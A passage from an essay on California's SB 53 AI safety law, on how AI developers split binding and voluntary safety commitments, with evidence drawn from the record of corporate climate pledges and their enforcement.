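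SB 53 limits this danger by making a framework compulsory, so a large developer can't respond by publishing nothing. But the developer can still put its cautious promises in the document the law covers and its ambitious ones elsewhere. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have two documents. OpenAI says it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and writes there that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. It keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

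Anthropic made the same division when it published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified, but it classed its own Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. That policy contained the pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Anthropic publicly explained why, but the 30-day rule may not have required an explanation, because it covers only the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements still applies to voluntary policies, because it covers everything a company says about managing catastrophic risk.

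Some companies have welcomed penalties. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited as a merit that developers would have to answer for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". Such a rule can help a careful company, because the company's promises become more believable and competitors take a greater risk by making promises they won't keep. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, so a company risks little by endorsing the bill.

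The evidence is better for pledges to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which companies have been making for much longer. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met them.

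The companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Jiang, Kim and Lu found news coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and no significant reaction from the stock market. Yet the companies' press coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced the targets. Companies therefore had an incentive to promise too much, because they could gain from a pledge and lose very little by missing it.

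These figures don't show that most pledges work. Some of the targets were probably easy to meet, and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020. An emissions total is also much easier to check than a judgement that a model is safe enough to release.

Stricter enforcement seems to make companies more guarded about climate pledges. New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS in 2024 over its promise to reach net zero emissions by 2040, alleging that it had no workable plan. In a settlement the next year, JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million and to describe net zero as a goal instead of a pledge. In Canada, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed nearly everything from its website in June 2024, as Parliament passed tougher rules on environmental claims. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada cited those rules when it dropped a pledge to provide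 $500 billion of sustainable finance, adding that it might have measured some of that finance wrongly.

The loss of a number that the bank itself didn't trust seems minor, and calling net zero a goal may be more honest if JBS had no plan for reaching it. But the Pathways Alliance may have deleted accurate information along with the doubtful claims. Penalties for AI pledges could also lead companies to withdraw both. A regulator can limit the loss of accurate information by punishing companies more severely for false statements and secret breaches than for honest failures.

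In the climate study, nearly four targets disappeared for every one that a company was known to have missed. California's 30-day rule is aimed at such disappearances, since a large developer can't legally drop a commitment from its framework without publishing the change. Researchers could find out whether the law is leading companies to promise less by comparing each new version of these frameworks with the last and checking which promises have moved to a voluntary document.
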